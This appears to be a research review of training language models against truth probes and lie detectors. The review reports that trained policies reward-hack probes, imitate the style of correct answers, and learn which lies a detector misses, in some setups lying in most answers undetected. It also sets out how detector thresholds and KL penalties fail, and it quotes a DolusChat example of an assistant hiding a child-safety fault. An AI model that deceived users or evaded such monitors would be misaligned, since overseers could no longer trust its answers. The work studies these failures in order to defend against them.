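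| Probe | Probe's AUROC | Mean score before | Mean score after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised (VINC) | 0.750 | 0.466 | 0.540 | 52.9% | 53.8% |
| Supervised (logistic regression) | 0.969 | 0.515 | over 0.625 | 52.9% | 51.8% |

Training against the better probe raised the score more and produced the worse policy. The fall in accuracy is weak evidence of reward hacking, because always giving the same answer would be right 50% of the time and GPT-2 XL had little accuracy to lose. The outputs are stronger evidence, because the mean score rose even though the policies answered requests for a review's sentiment with phrases such as "Sparse arrays" or "Let us know".

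The AUROC of 0.969 applies to statements that end in a sentiment label. The probe was not trained on statements that ended in nonsense, so its scores for them were unrelated to truth. Macijauskas suggests that the supervised probe did more damage because its scores were closer to 0 and 1. Suppose the supervised probe gives two meaningless answers 0.95 and 0.05, while the unsupervised probe gives them 0.55 and 0.45. With a KL coefficient of 0.2, the starting value in these runs, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by e^(0.9/0.2), or 90, under the supervised probe and by e^(0.1/0.2), or 1.6, under the unsupervised one. Fitting a probe to clear labels makes it more confident, and it can remain confident on text that those labels never covered.

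Unsupervised probes are still not a good choice. Macijauskas also scored film-review answers, about half of them deliberately wrong, and neither VINC nor CCS separated the right answers from the wrong ones well. Training on such a score changes the policy's truthfulness very little.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. The policy exploited both the supervised and the unsupervised reward model, but with the unsupervised one it took much longer to do so and stayed closer to the reference model. These reward models are not truth probes, so the comparison is loose.

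### Higher accuracy on yes/no questions

Macijauskas concluded that GPT-2 XL was too weak to answer in the requested format, and replaced it with two versions of Vicuna 7B, a chatbot built on LLaMA. The new task was QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains enough information to answer a question. Vicuna already did well on three of the other datasets but had room to improve on QNLI. The supervised probe for this task had an AUROC of 0.940.

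Macijauskas used a new prompt that instructed Vicuna to answer only "Yes" or "No", and limited its answers to two tokens. Vicuna still occasionally wrote something else. The probe gave some of these malformed answers very high scores and others very low ones, and in many runs they became more frequent during training. Macijauskas therefore stopped scoring them with the probe and gave each a reward of −1, lower than any score the probe can return. Training became much more stable, and the policies settled on the two valid answers.

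| Policy | QNLI, training prompt | QNLI, original prompt | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B-v1.3 | 58.3% → 81.2% | 55.8% → 60.3% | 47.0% → 48.6% |
| Vicuna 7B-v1.5 | 69.0% → 87.0% | 68.5% → 70.5% | 49.9% → 51.4% |

The large gains needed at most 8,192 training examples and two hours on eight GPUs. The mean reward peaked at about 0.8, close to the policies' measured accuracy, so there is little sign of overoptimisation up to that point.

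With only two valid answers, though, the policy has few ways to exploit the probe. It can't raise its score with unusual wording, and it gains from a wrong answer only on questions where the probe scores that answer higher. If the probe scores the right answer higher on 90% of questions, a policy that maximises the score perfectly is right 90% of the time. In free text, full optimisation can make the policy much worse.

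The gains also depended heavily on the prompt. With the standard QNLI prompt, accuracy rose by only 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points, so much of the improvement may be specific to one task and prompt format. Macijauskas had fitted the probe to 10,000 labelled QNLI examples, which means the policy was indirectly learning from those labels. The dissertation includes no comparison with a policy fine-tuned directly on the same labels, so it is unclear whether using the probe added anything.

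Macijauskas reads the TruthfulQA results as a sign that truthfulness improved more broadly. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the policies had not trained on it. Their scores rose by about 1.5 points on TruthfulQA and by at most 0.5 points on three general benchmarks. The larger gain on TruthfulQA is suggestive, but it is still small and comes from one checkpoint of each policy, with no estimate of how much it would vary between runs.

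### Reward hacking, training collapse and the KL penalty

Both Vicuna runs later collapsed. Some of the trained weights became "not a number" values, which result from failed calculations, and the policies then wrote only nonsense. The results above come from checkpoints saved before this happened. Every Vicuna run failed this way before completing one pass through the 95,000 training questions. Smaller batches delayed the failure. Lower learning rates slowed improvement and did not reliably prevent the failure.

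In the final collapse the reward fell to −1, whereas GPT-2 XL's reward had risen, so the collapse was not reward hacking. Reward hacking and instability can still interact. Before Macijauskas introduced the −1 rule, the probe rewarded some malformed answers, which made them more common and training less stable. If a policy starts to write nonsense, a developer can tell which problem it has by checking whether the probe's score is rising or falling.

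These experiments provide little evidence about how well a KL penalty works. Macijauskas used one throughout, trying starting coefficients of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 in what the dissertation calls a somewhat ad hoc way, then chose 0.2 for Vicuna. The dissertation has no controlled comparison of these values, no run without a penalty, and no record of how far each policy moved from its starting point. A KL penalty at an ordinary setting didn't prevent reward hacking in these runs, but we can't tell from them whether a stronger one would have.

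The KL penalty may have helped little in the GPT-2 XL runs. If the untrained model already wrote nonsense in reply to these prompts, as Macijauskas's diagnosis implies, the policy didn't have to move far to write the kinds of nonsense that scored well. Under the limit derived earlier, KL ≤ (gain in mean score)/β, a gain of 0.11 at β = 0.2 allows a divergence of at most about 0.55 nats. This assumes that the coefficient stayed at its starting value and that the policy improved on the penalised objective. If so, a small divergence was enough to raise the score substantially.

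The −1 rule depends on the answer itself, whereas the KL penalty depends on how far the policy has moved. Suppose the probe gives a malformed answer 0.9 and a valid but wrong answer 0.1. At β = 0.2, the best policy multiplies the odds of the malformed answer over the valid one by e⁴, or about 55. With the rule, it divides them by e^5.5, or about 245. Macijauskas credits the rule with much of the added stability, but the policy, task, prompt and answer length had also changed since the failed runs, so the rule's separate effect is unknown.

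An output-validity rule of this kind takes little compute and is hard to exploit when a program can list every acceptable answer. It doesn't catch valid answers that are false. No program can list every acceptable paragraph of free text, so the developer needs a second learned scorer to judge whether the text is a proper answer, and a policy can also learn to exploit that scorer.

### A correctness probe with an AUROC of 0.98

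Published runs with a probe as the only reward are rare. The closest later case is *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a course project from Stanford's CS224R class. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. A program can check any answer exactly, so they could track true performance at every step.

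Their probe predicts whether the model's answer will be correct. This is close to truthfulness, since a wrong equation amounts to a false claim about the puzzle. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations at the token that ends the model's written reasoning. After the model had trained for 100 steps with rewards from the checking program, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.98 on new puzzles. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest out of 16 samples raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

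Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained for another 100 steps with the probe's score as the whole reward. One run started from the model already trained with the checking program, or verifier. The probe had been trained on this model's responses. The other run started from an earlier model trained only on worked examples. The verifier gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 otherwise, but its score did not affect training in these runs.

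| Step | Verifier-trained start: probe | Verifier | KL | Earlier start: probe | Verifier | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

Both policies ended with almost perfect probe scores and much worse answers. In a separate test, the accuracy of the first answer in each response fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in the first run and from 29.0% to 7.3% in the second. The first run held steady for about 30 steps before declining, while the second got worse from the start. Neither had a clear early improvement that a limit on divergence could have preserved.

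The policies had learned to imitate the style of correct solutions. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven stylistic markers, including "let me", "step by step" and claims to have verified the answer. In the verifier-trained model, 15% of responses had at least three of these markers, and responses with more markers were somewhat more likely to be correct (a correlation of 0.32). By the end of the second probe-trained run, every response had at least three, and the correlation had dropped to 0.03. The policy from that run was asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, and answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

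This was easier because the probe reads the activations before the policy writes its final answer, so the answer itself cannot change the reward. A policy that reasons in a convincing style gets the same reward whether its final equation is right or wrong.

The KL penalty had almost no effect in these runs. Its coefficient was 0.001, and Yeung and Ramaswamy never varied it. With that coefficient, a gain of 0.54 in the mean score would outweigh the penalty for any divergence below 540 nats. The KL figures in the table are too small to be divergences per response from the starting model if the scorer was fixed. Raising the mean of a fixed score between 0 and 1 from 0.45 to 0.99 requires at least 0.74 nats per response, twice the reported 0.37. The figures may be averages per token. Part of the rise may also have come from changes in the scorer, because the model whose activations the probe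 read was regularly reloaded from the latest checkpoint during training.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training gave the probe's direction some control over the model's answers. Before training, adding this direction to the activations affected accuracy about as much as adding a random one. After the first run, adding the probe's direction at one strength gave 25.3% accuracy, compared with 17.0% for a random direction. With about 100 test cases, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, and the random direction did better at a greater strength.

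The main result is much clearer than this one because accuracy fell by more than 20 points from both starting points. It still comes from a course report on one small model, one puzzle and one KL coefficient. The researchers replicated the probe's accuracy in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but did not train that model on the probe's score.

### Combining the probe with a check on the answer

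Yeung and Ramaswamy tried two ways to use the probe without making its score the whole reward. The first multiplies the probe's score by the verifier's. A wrong answer earns at most 0.1, even with a perfect probe score, while a correct answer with a probe score of 0.9 earns 0.9. The second samples eight responses to each puzzle and trains only on the four with the highest probe scores, whose rewards come from the verifier alone.

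| Training signal | Accuracy of first answer | Answers per response |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 58.3% | 1.83 |
| Verifier × probe | 61.1% | 2.32 |
| Probe selects, verifier rewards | 59.8% | 0.91 |

Neither design led to the collapse seen with the probe alone. The gains in accuracy are small, and Yeung and Ramaswamy don't consider them statistically significant. For the product, the more cautious test, which counts one response per puzzle, gives p ≈ 0.18. Selection had a larger effect on style, halving the average number of answers per response to 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe this as learning to commit early, but it also means that at least 9% of responses contained no answer.

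The verifier protects the policy by limiting how much reward the probe's mistakes can produce. But multiplying the probe's score by the verifier's result requires a way to verify every answer, and a developer who has one has little need for a truth probe. Combining the two is most useful when the available check covers only part of what matters, and other researchers have used probes this way.

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, used a probe to discourage padding, meaning reasoning that continues after the model could already give the right answer. A correct response earns no reward if the probe rates it as too padded, and a wrong response never earns a reward. The probe reads a frozen copy of the base model. On programming problems, a separate language model that never saw the probe's scores judged 73% of responses to be free of padding, up from 49% with ordinary training. After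 training, the original probe could still separate padded from unpadded responses perfectly. Final accuracy was 18.3%, compared with 21.4% for ordinary training, a difference of four problems out of 131. The result shows that training against a frozen probe doesn't always end in reward hacking, though padding is easier to define than truth.

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, came closer to truthfulness. Their system answers questions from supplied documents, and its reward is

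R = α · F1 − λ · H

F1 measures word overlap with a known correct answer, and H is the risk that the answer is false, as estimated by a small classifier trained once on true and false TruthfulQA answers. The constants α and λ weight the two parts. Overlap alone does little to discourage a policy from adding invented details to a correct answer, and H is meant to discourage this. Across three base models, the share of answers with unsupported claims was 3.3 to 10.7 percentage points lower than for the strongest competing system, and average task scores also rose. The penalty for changes in the policy compared it with its own recent version, not a fixed reference model, so the known correct answers probably did more than the penalty to stop training from going wrong.

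A probe can also be used to penalise one known kind of cheating. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the policy could earn full reward on a version of Countdown by reading a prohibited file. A penalty based on a probe for prohibited actions suppressed this behaviour. The original probe became less reliable in some cases as the policy changed, but a refitted probe scored 0.97–0.98 at every checkpoint.

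Some evidence suggests that a developer may not need to check every answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from a language model's yes/no judgements of the policy's solutions. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept increasing. Giving the judge the correct answers for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. That judge could compare the solution with the correct answer in its prompt. A truth probe cannot do this unless the developer builds that ability in, so a few known answers might help a probe less, or the developer might have to use them through a separate verifier.

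## Experiments that used a lie detector to label training data

Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector only to decide which training examples an expert should check, so the detector influenced training without supplying the reward. They then measured how often the resulting policy lied, and repeated the training with detectors of different sensitivity and with different KL coefficients. Their study is therefore the most direct test to date of how well a KL penalty stops a policy from exploiting a truthfulness probe.

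### How the detector changes the labels

Cundy and Gleave's method, SOLiD (scalable oversight via lie detectors), is meant to save on expert checking. An inexpensive labeller judges most responses, and an expert sees only those that the detector flags. Cundy's talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* gives the example of a coding agent's transcript, which could cost thousands of dollars to examine closely for deception.

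To test the method, Cundy and Gleave had commercial language models write DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 simulated conversations. In each one, the system prompt gives an AI assistant several facts, at least one of which it has a reason to hide. A user asks a related question, and the dataset supplies a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the fault, while the deceptive one says everything is normal. They used 5% of the examples to build the detector, another 5% to test the final policies, and the remaining 58,500 pairs as preference data.

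A script stood in for the human labellers. It gave a lie that the detector missed a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a caught lie −1, then chose between the two answers at random with

P(lie chosen) = e^(lie's reward) / (e^(lie's reward) + e^(truth's reward))

An uncaught lie therefore wins e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%, of its comparisons. A caught lie wins 12%. (The paper's text gives 5% for caught lies, but its formula gives 12%.)

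Cundy and Gleave fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the chosen answers from the preference pairs to get the reference model, and trained a reward model on the pairs. They then trained policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In GRPO, the policy generates eight answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that the reward model scores above the group's average more likely. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, so the policy doesn't generate any answers during training.

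GPT-4o judged whether the final policies' answers were deceptive, and agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 answers. With that error rate, a measured deception rate of 5–10% may be hard to distinguish from zero. The judge's instructions gave a refusal as an example of a truthful response, so a policy that avoided the question could have been scored as honest.

### How often the policies lied

With GRPO, the policies' honesty depended sharply on the detector's true positive rate (TPR), the share of the dataset's lies that it caught. The policies were mostly honest when the TPR was above about 90%. When it was low, they lied in more than 85% of their answers, and the detector used in training missed almost all of these lies.

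The paper is inconsistent about the TPR at which the switch happens. The main text gives about 70% in one place and 75% in another, while an appendix gives about 60%. Cundy and Gleave grouped the results into bins 5 percentage points wide and ran as few as two random seeds per setting, so their results show only roughly where the switch happens.

DPO policies lied gradually more often as the TPR fell, but they lied in under 25% of their answers at TPRs that Cundy and Gleave consider realistic. The highest rate at any TPR was 65%, according to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from FAR.AI, the research organisation where Cundy and Gleave work.

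The difference probably comes from exploration. GRPO samples eight answers to the same question and scores each with the reward model, so the policy can gradually learn what the high-scoring lies have in common. DPO trains on one fixed pair per question, so the policy can learn that the labels often favour lies, but it gets much less information about which lies they favour.

DPO's honesty may therefore come partly from weaker learning. Cundy and Gleave note that DPO usually does somewhat worse than GRPO in post-training, although the gap is rarely this large. DolusChat has no measure of how useful an answer is, so the experiments can't show how much usefulness a developer would give up by choosing DPO.

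### Why lying pays even when the detector catches most lies

If the detector caught lies at random, the average reward for a lie would be

TPR · (−1) + (1 − TPR) · 2 = 2 − 3 · TPR

A truthful response earns a reward of 1, so lying would earn more on average only if the TPR were below one third. The preference labels raise this threshold slightly. A reward model that couldn't distinguish caught from uncaught lies would learn only how often lies win overall, and lies win more than half of their comparisons when the TPR is below about 38%.

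The table applies both calculations to three policies that Cundy and Gleave examined closely, using 100 prompts for each.

| Algorithm | TPR in training | Average reward if lies are caught at random | Comparisons that lies win | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |

At a TPR of 57%, a policy that chose lies at random from the dataset would earn 0.29 per answer, far less than it would earn by telling the truth. But the GRPO policy lied 93% of the time, and almost all of its answers scored below the detector's threshold. It must have learned which kinds of lie the detector misses. The policy had no access to the detector, but the reward model had learned this information from the preference labels.

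A detector's true positive rate (TPR) is measured on the lies in a dataset, but a trained policy doesn't tell those lies in the same proportions. Whether lying increases the policy's reward depends only on the share of its own lies that the detector catches, and training can reduce that share almost to zero.

Cundy and Gleave could not explain the abruptness of the switch by the reward model's accuracy alone. In one set of runs, lowering the TPR from 88% to 70% raised the share of uncaught lies that the reward model recognised from about 35% to 55%, but the policy's rate of lying rose from about 25% to 90%. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty may explain some of the abruptness, because its exponential means that a modest change in the average reward for lying can turn a mostly honest policy into a mostly dishonest one. Suppose the reference model lies 5% of the time and all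 lies earn the same reward. At β = 0.1, the default in these experiments, the best policy lies 25% of the time if a lie earns 0.18 more than the truth, and 90% of the time if it earns 0.51 more.

Random expert checks would be harder to exploit, because no feature of a lie predicts whether an expert will see it. They can also be competitive with SOLiD. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, SOLiD uses 54,600 expert labels on 120,000 responses. If the developer assigned the same number of labels at random, experts would see 45.5% of the lies, and the average reward for a lie would be 0.64, still below the reward for the truth.

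The detector is more useful when lies are rare. If 10% of responses are lies and the detector is fitted to only 300 of them, SOLiD needs 18,000 expert labels. Random checks with the same number of labels would catch only 15% of lies and leave an average reward of 1.55 for lying, compared with −0.4 under SOLiD. The −0.4 figure assumes that the policy doesn't learn to evade the detector. (The paper gives somewhat different values for random checks, but the values here follow from its formula and lead to the same conclusion.)

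### What the KL penalty changed

Cundy and Gleave tested the penalty by fixing the detector's threshold and varying β. With a TPR of about 68%, GRPO policies trained at β below 0.05 gave undetected deceptive answers about 90% of the time. The rate of deception fell towards zero as β increased. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports a smaller drop for the same experiment, from a peak of 95% to about 25% as β rose from 0 to 0.5.

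The earlier formula predicts an effect of this size. An uncaught lie is meant to earn one point more than the truth, so the best policy multiplies the odds of such a lie by e^(1/β). If the reference model told these lies 5% of the time, the best policy would tell them 28% of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99% of the time at β = 0.1. The penalty limits this increase only when β is large compared with the extra reward for an uncaught lie.

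With a TPR of about 91%, β mattered much less, and Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model had too few uncaught lies to learn from. In 58,500 pairs, a detector with a TPR of 68% misses about 18,700 lies, and one with a TPR of 91% misses about 5,300. If this explanation is right, no TPR is safe in general, because a larger dataset, or a reward model that learns from fewer examples, could make evasion possible even at 91%.

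Raising this detector's TPR from the lower value to the higher one increased its false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. This adds little work, since an expert would have to check about ten truthful answers in every thousand instead of one. The higher TPR also made the policy mostly honest over a much wider range of β. If a developer can handle the extra checking, a more sensitive threshold therefore looks like a better first step than a stronger penalty, although a TPR above 99% would have required flagging more than 10% of truthful answers.

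Changing β made no significant difference to DPO, whose policies lied less than 10% of the time even with a very weak KL penalty. However, Cundy and Gleave ran this test with a detector TPR of about 90%, where β had little effect on GRPO either. The test therefore doesn't show that DPO policies would still rarely lie under a weak penalty if the detector missed a third of the lies.

The weakest penalties also damaged the writing. At β = 0.001, the GRPO policy's answers all followed one template with a few details changed, while at β = 0.1 they were varied and fluent. Repetitive text is easy to notice, so a developer might raise β just enough to restore normal writing. But when the TPR was below the switch, policies trained with the default β of 0.1 wrote fluently and still lied in most of their answers.

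A related experiment supports the claim that the KL penalty can help. In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues, also from FAR.AI, put deception probes directly into the reward. According to a summary by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), policies learned to evade the probes, but a sufficiently strong KL penalty or a suitable weight on the probe's score prevented this evasion.

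### Where the honesty came from

A KL penalty can keep a policy honest only if the reference model is honest. In these experiments, the fine-tuned reference model rarely lied, whichever detector was used to label its training data. The original Llama model lied more often, giving deceptive answers to about 22% of the test prompts. In many of these cases, either the system prompt said that someone was forcing the assistant to lie, or the lie was trivial.

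The reference model's honesty is hard to explain, because Cundy and Gleave trained it on the answers that the script had chosen, and at a TPR of 68% about 31% of those answers were lies. A model that copied its training data would have lied at about that rate. They suggest that one pass through noisy data may not have been enough for the model to learn the pattern. If so, longer fine-tuning could have produced a dishonest reference model, and a strong KL penalty would then have kept the policy close to it.

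The follow-up by Hollinsworth and colleagues tests this point across many more models. They used regression to predict how often a final policy told undetected lies from two measurements: how often its reference model told such lies, and how strongly its reward model preferred them to the truth. In all fourteen groups of experiments, the estimates linked higher values of both measurements to more undetected lying. In twelve groups, the two effects did not differ significantly in size. In the other two, the reward model's preference had the larger effect, and the reference model's effect was indistinguishable from zero. Some groups were too small to reveal a difference, and a third factor such as model size could influence all three quantities. The overall pattern still fits the purpose of the penalty, which is to keep the final policy close to the reference model.

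Developers who copy this method should therefore measure the reference model's honesty before they rely on the KL penalty. They often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred answers. If the labellers sometimes prefer lies, this can teach the model to lie before reinforcement learning begins.

### Lies that a stricter threshold would catch

Many of the lies from the GRPO policy trained at a TPR of 57% evaded the detector by scoring below its threshold, but still scored well above the truthful answers in the dataset. A developer could catch many of these lies by lowering the threshold, though this would also flag more honest answers.

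This pattern arises because a lie receives a reward of 2 whether it scores just below the threshold or far below it, so the policy gains nothing by lowering its score further. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment, by contrast, the probe's score was itself the reward, so every improvement in the score increased the reward, and the policies ended with almost perfect scores. Using the detector for labels may therefore leave it more useful after training, provided that the developer monitors the finished policy with a stricter threshold or a separate detector.

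Lowering the threshold works less well for a mostly honest policy. The DPO policy trained at a TPR of 82% told the truth 85% of the time, but its detector scores were elevated overall, so a lower threshold would have flagged many of its true answers. The GRPO policy trained at a TPR of 95% had scores close to those of honest answers in the dataset, as expected from a policy that lied 8% of the time.

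In all these measurements, the detector was a frozen probe on the original Llama model, so the policies could lower their scores only by changing what they wrote. Cundy and Gleave had found in manual tests that this was possible. Their detector still detected a lie when they translated it into Russian or turned it into verse, but it gave a score of only 0.07 to a false answer written in the style of the dataset's truthful ones.

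### Better reward models and larger language models

A better reward model made the policy lie more in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, whereas Gao and colleagues found that better reward models made overoptimisation less severe. Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model on the script's exact rewards, so it didn't have to infer them from noisy choices. With this model, GRPO policies became honest only above a TPR of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model, according to the same appendix. The labels favoured uncaught lies, and the more accurate reward model reproduced that preference more closely.

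This could be a problem at scale, because larger reward models should also learn the labels more accurately. Detectors also improve with model size, with AUROC rising from 0.981 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.995 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Cundy and Gleave trained policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size, though all three were mostly honest when the TPR was above 90%.

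Hollinsworth and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, extended the experiment to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They used CISPO, a variant of GRPO, and adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near 0.15, so that policies of different sizes moved about equally far from their reference models.

At a TPR of 99%, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The downward trend was robust for Llama at TPRs of 80% and above, and for Qwen at 90% and above. Larger reward models learned a stronger preference for undetected lies, at least at TPRs up to 80%, but larger reference models were more honest, which offset this preference.

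Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as detected only if the detector gave it a probability above 99.9%, whatever threshold they had used in training. This may partly explain why the rate was 14% even with a detector that catches 99% of lies, since the more sensitive training threshold might have caught some of the lies counted as undetected.

The follow-up also reproduced the failure at low TPRs. When models wrote their own truthful and deceptive training answers, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained at a TPR of 64% gave deceptive answers to 84% of the test prompts. A 70-billion-parameter policy trained at a TPR of 60% did so for 78%, so the larger model was not much more honest.

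Holding the KL divergence at 0.15 nats evidently did not prevent this. If that were the divergence for a whole answer, the bound derived earlier would allow a policy to lie 84% of the time only if its reference model lied at least 59% of the time. The figure is more likely an average per token. The divergence over a 200-token answer could then be about 30 nats, enough for the policy to replace almost any truthful answer with a lie.

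Hollinsworth and colleagues did not repeat the test of different β values at a fixed TPR, so Cundy and Gleave's main result about the KL penalty has not been replicated. The closest check compared their adjusted penalty with a fixed β. The two methods gave similar rates of undetected lying, although the KL divergences differed widely. This is reassuring for comparisons between the two studies and suggests that the detector's TPR mattered more than the size of the divergence over the range tested.

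### Detectors trained on different data

Cundy and Gleave's detection task was easy, because they trained their detector on lies from the same dataset it was used to label. Developers will often lack labelled lies for their task. Hollinsworth and colleagues labelled DolusChat using detectors trained on the MASK benchmark or on simple true and false statements.

When Hollinsworth and colleagues set these detectors to the same TPR as the original one, the policies told undetected lies about equally often, but the false positive rates differed widely. They report that, at a TPR of 90%, the detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful answers for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Detectors trained on MASK flagged 3.7% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen, while the one trained on simple facts flagged 14% for Llama. At the rates for Qwen with MASK, an expert would have to check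 about half of all truthful answers, so the detector would save the developer very little work.

A detector trained on answers from commercial models also worked poorly on the trained model's own answers. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector flagged more than half of the truthful answers at high true positive rates. Training the detector on the model's own answers largely solved the problem.

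These comparisons may understate the risk to honesty, because they hold the TPR on the new data constant. A developer without truth labels for that data couldn't measure the TPR, and a threshold chosen on the old data might catch far fewer lies than expected. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026) tested other lie detectors and found that those fine-tuned on models' own lies barely beat simple prompting on unfamiliar kinds of lie. If a TPR of 90% on familiar lies fell to 60% on new ones, GRPO training could produce a policy that lies most of the time.

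False positives are also a concern for SOLiD-Defer, a version of the method that gives every flagged answer a low reward instead of asking an expert to label it. With a TPR of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, it would save 48,600 expert labels. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, it worked about as well as the full method at TPRs of 80–90%, but one policy trained at 95% lied much more than expected. They suspect that giving truthful answers low rewards gave the reward model extra information about what the detector flags. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this problem. In their runs, policies trained with either version gave undetected lies in roughly 10–20% of answers at TPRs of 90% and above, even with a detector that had many false positives.

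### Limits of the evidence and advice to developers

All of these policies were trained on DolusChat with the same scripted preferences. Every pair contrasts a truthful answer with a lie, whereas most pairs in real preference data differ in other ways, such as clarity or completeness. The scripted preferences are also based on the assumption that labellers prefer lies they don't notice, which makes the test harsher than many real cases. Real labellers may be fooled only on some topics. A policy might then learn to lie only on those topics, and an average deception rate could hide this.

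The conversations in DolusChat also always include the truth. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that a monitor that only reads the text would spot such lies easily and do better than a probe. DolusChat is therefore useful for studying how policies respond to an imperfect detector, but it doesn't show that probes can catch lies about facts that only the model knows. Neither study trained models that reason at length before answering.

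Cundy and Gleave advise developers to use detectors with a TPR above 90% on the relevant kind of data, to prefer algorithms that explore less, such as DPO, and to keep the policy close to a trusted, honest reference model. They also recommend using a separate monitor, not used in training, to check whether the policy has adapted to the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues would prioritise varied training data for the detector, because good data makes a high TPR practical.

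The advice about the KL penalty may be the hardest to follow. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the β values they used are practical for the most advanced models, since developers of reasoning models now use much smaller ones. However, keeping the KL divergence small may not always hinder training much. The divergence of 0.15 in the follow-up is twice the final value of 0.075 reported for Olmo 3, an open reasoning model, though Hollinsworth and colleagues expect the most aggressive training runs to diverge further.

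## Using hallucination probes as rewards for long factual answers

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, trained a policy for long factual answers, with probes as the main source of reward. They report that the full system, which keeps running probes and corrections while the model answers, reduced hallucinations (false claims that the model makes up) by 58%. The trained policy by itself reduced them by 10%.

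### How the system finds, corrects and grades claims

The policy was Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and the questions covered fields such as medicine, law and history. To train the probes, Prasad and colleagues collected about 77,000 answers from the original model, with an average of 65 checkable claims each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, listed the claims and checked each one twice with web search. It found support for 65% of them and rejected 23%, which the paper counts as hallucinations. The rest were undecided.

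The system works in four stages:

1. A localisation probe marks the spans of text that make factual claims.
2. A classification probe estimates how likely each claim is to be false, and flags it if the estimate is at least 0.7.
3. In a separate context, the policy decides whether to maintain, correct or retract the flagged claim, and writes a short passage that does so.
4. A reward probe grades the passage. Corrections and retractions have separate probes, because a good retraction only has to withdraw the right detail, while a good correction must also replace it with a true one.

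All four probes learned from Gemini's labels, and during training they read activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma. They are small neural networks that combine activations from many tokens, so they are more flexible than the logistic regressions in most earlier experiments.

The original Gemma also checks each passage for readability and substance. An unreadable or badly formatted passage earns −0.2, and one that is vague or doesn't carry out the chosen action earns 0. Any other passage earns the probe's score, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions earn 65% of that amount, and training also applies a penalty to them that rises whenever they exceed 40% of the total.

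Retractions needed a penalty because early in training the policy learned to retract false claims rather than correct them. After 60 steps, it successfully retracted 50% of the false claims that the probe had flagged, up from 13%, but corrected only 3%, down from 4%. By step 360, the last, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

The training rewarded only these short passages, about 180 tokens each, so the 10% improvement in the long answers' accuracy is a side effect.

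### Where the 58% comes from

The final test used 999 new questions. The figures in the table come from applying the paper's formula to the averages in its appendix. An unresolved error is either a false claim that the policy failed to correct or retract, or a true claim that it wrongly changed.

| System | Unresolved errors per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 17.5 | none |
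| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original model, corrections inserted in the answer | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained policy, corrections kept separate | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained policy, corrections inserted | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained policy, best of 32 corrections inserted | 7.4 | 58% |

In the full system, the policy makes 9.6 false claims per answer, resolves 3.1 of them and wrongly changes 0.9 true ones, which leaves 9.6 − 3.1 + 0.9 = 7.4 errors. About 10 of the 58 percentage points of reduction in errors come from the trained policy making fewer false claims, 15.8 instead of 17.5. Another 35 come from inserted corrections affecting the rest of the answer, which lowers the number of false claims further, to 9.6. The remaining 12.5 are the net effect of the corrections and retractions themselves.

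Prasad and colleagues suggest that the effect on later text is large because correcting an early error prevents claims that would have built on it, and because having a correction in the text may make the model more careful. Much of this effect occurs without training. The original model made about a quarter fewer false claims when the system inserted corrections, even though those corrections resolved only 21% of the false claims that the probe flagged.

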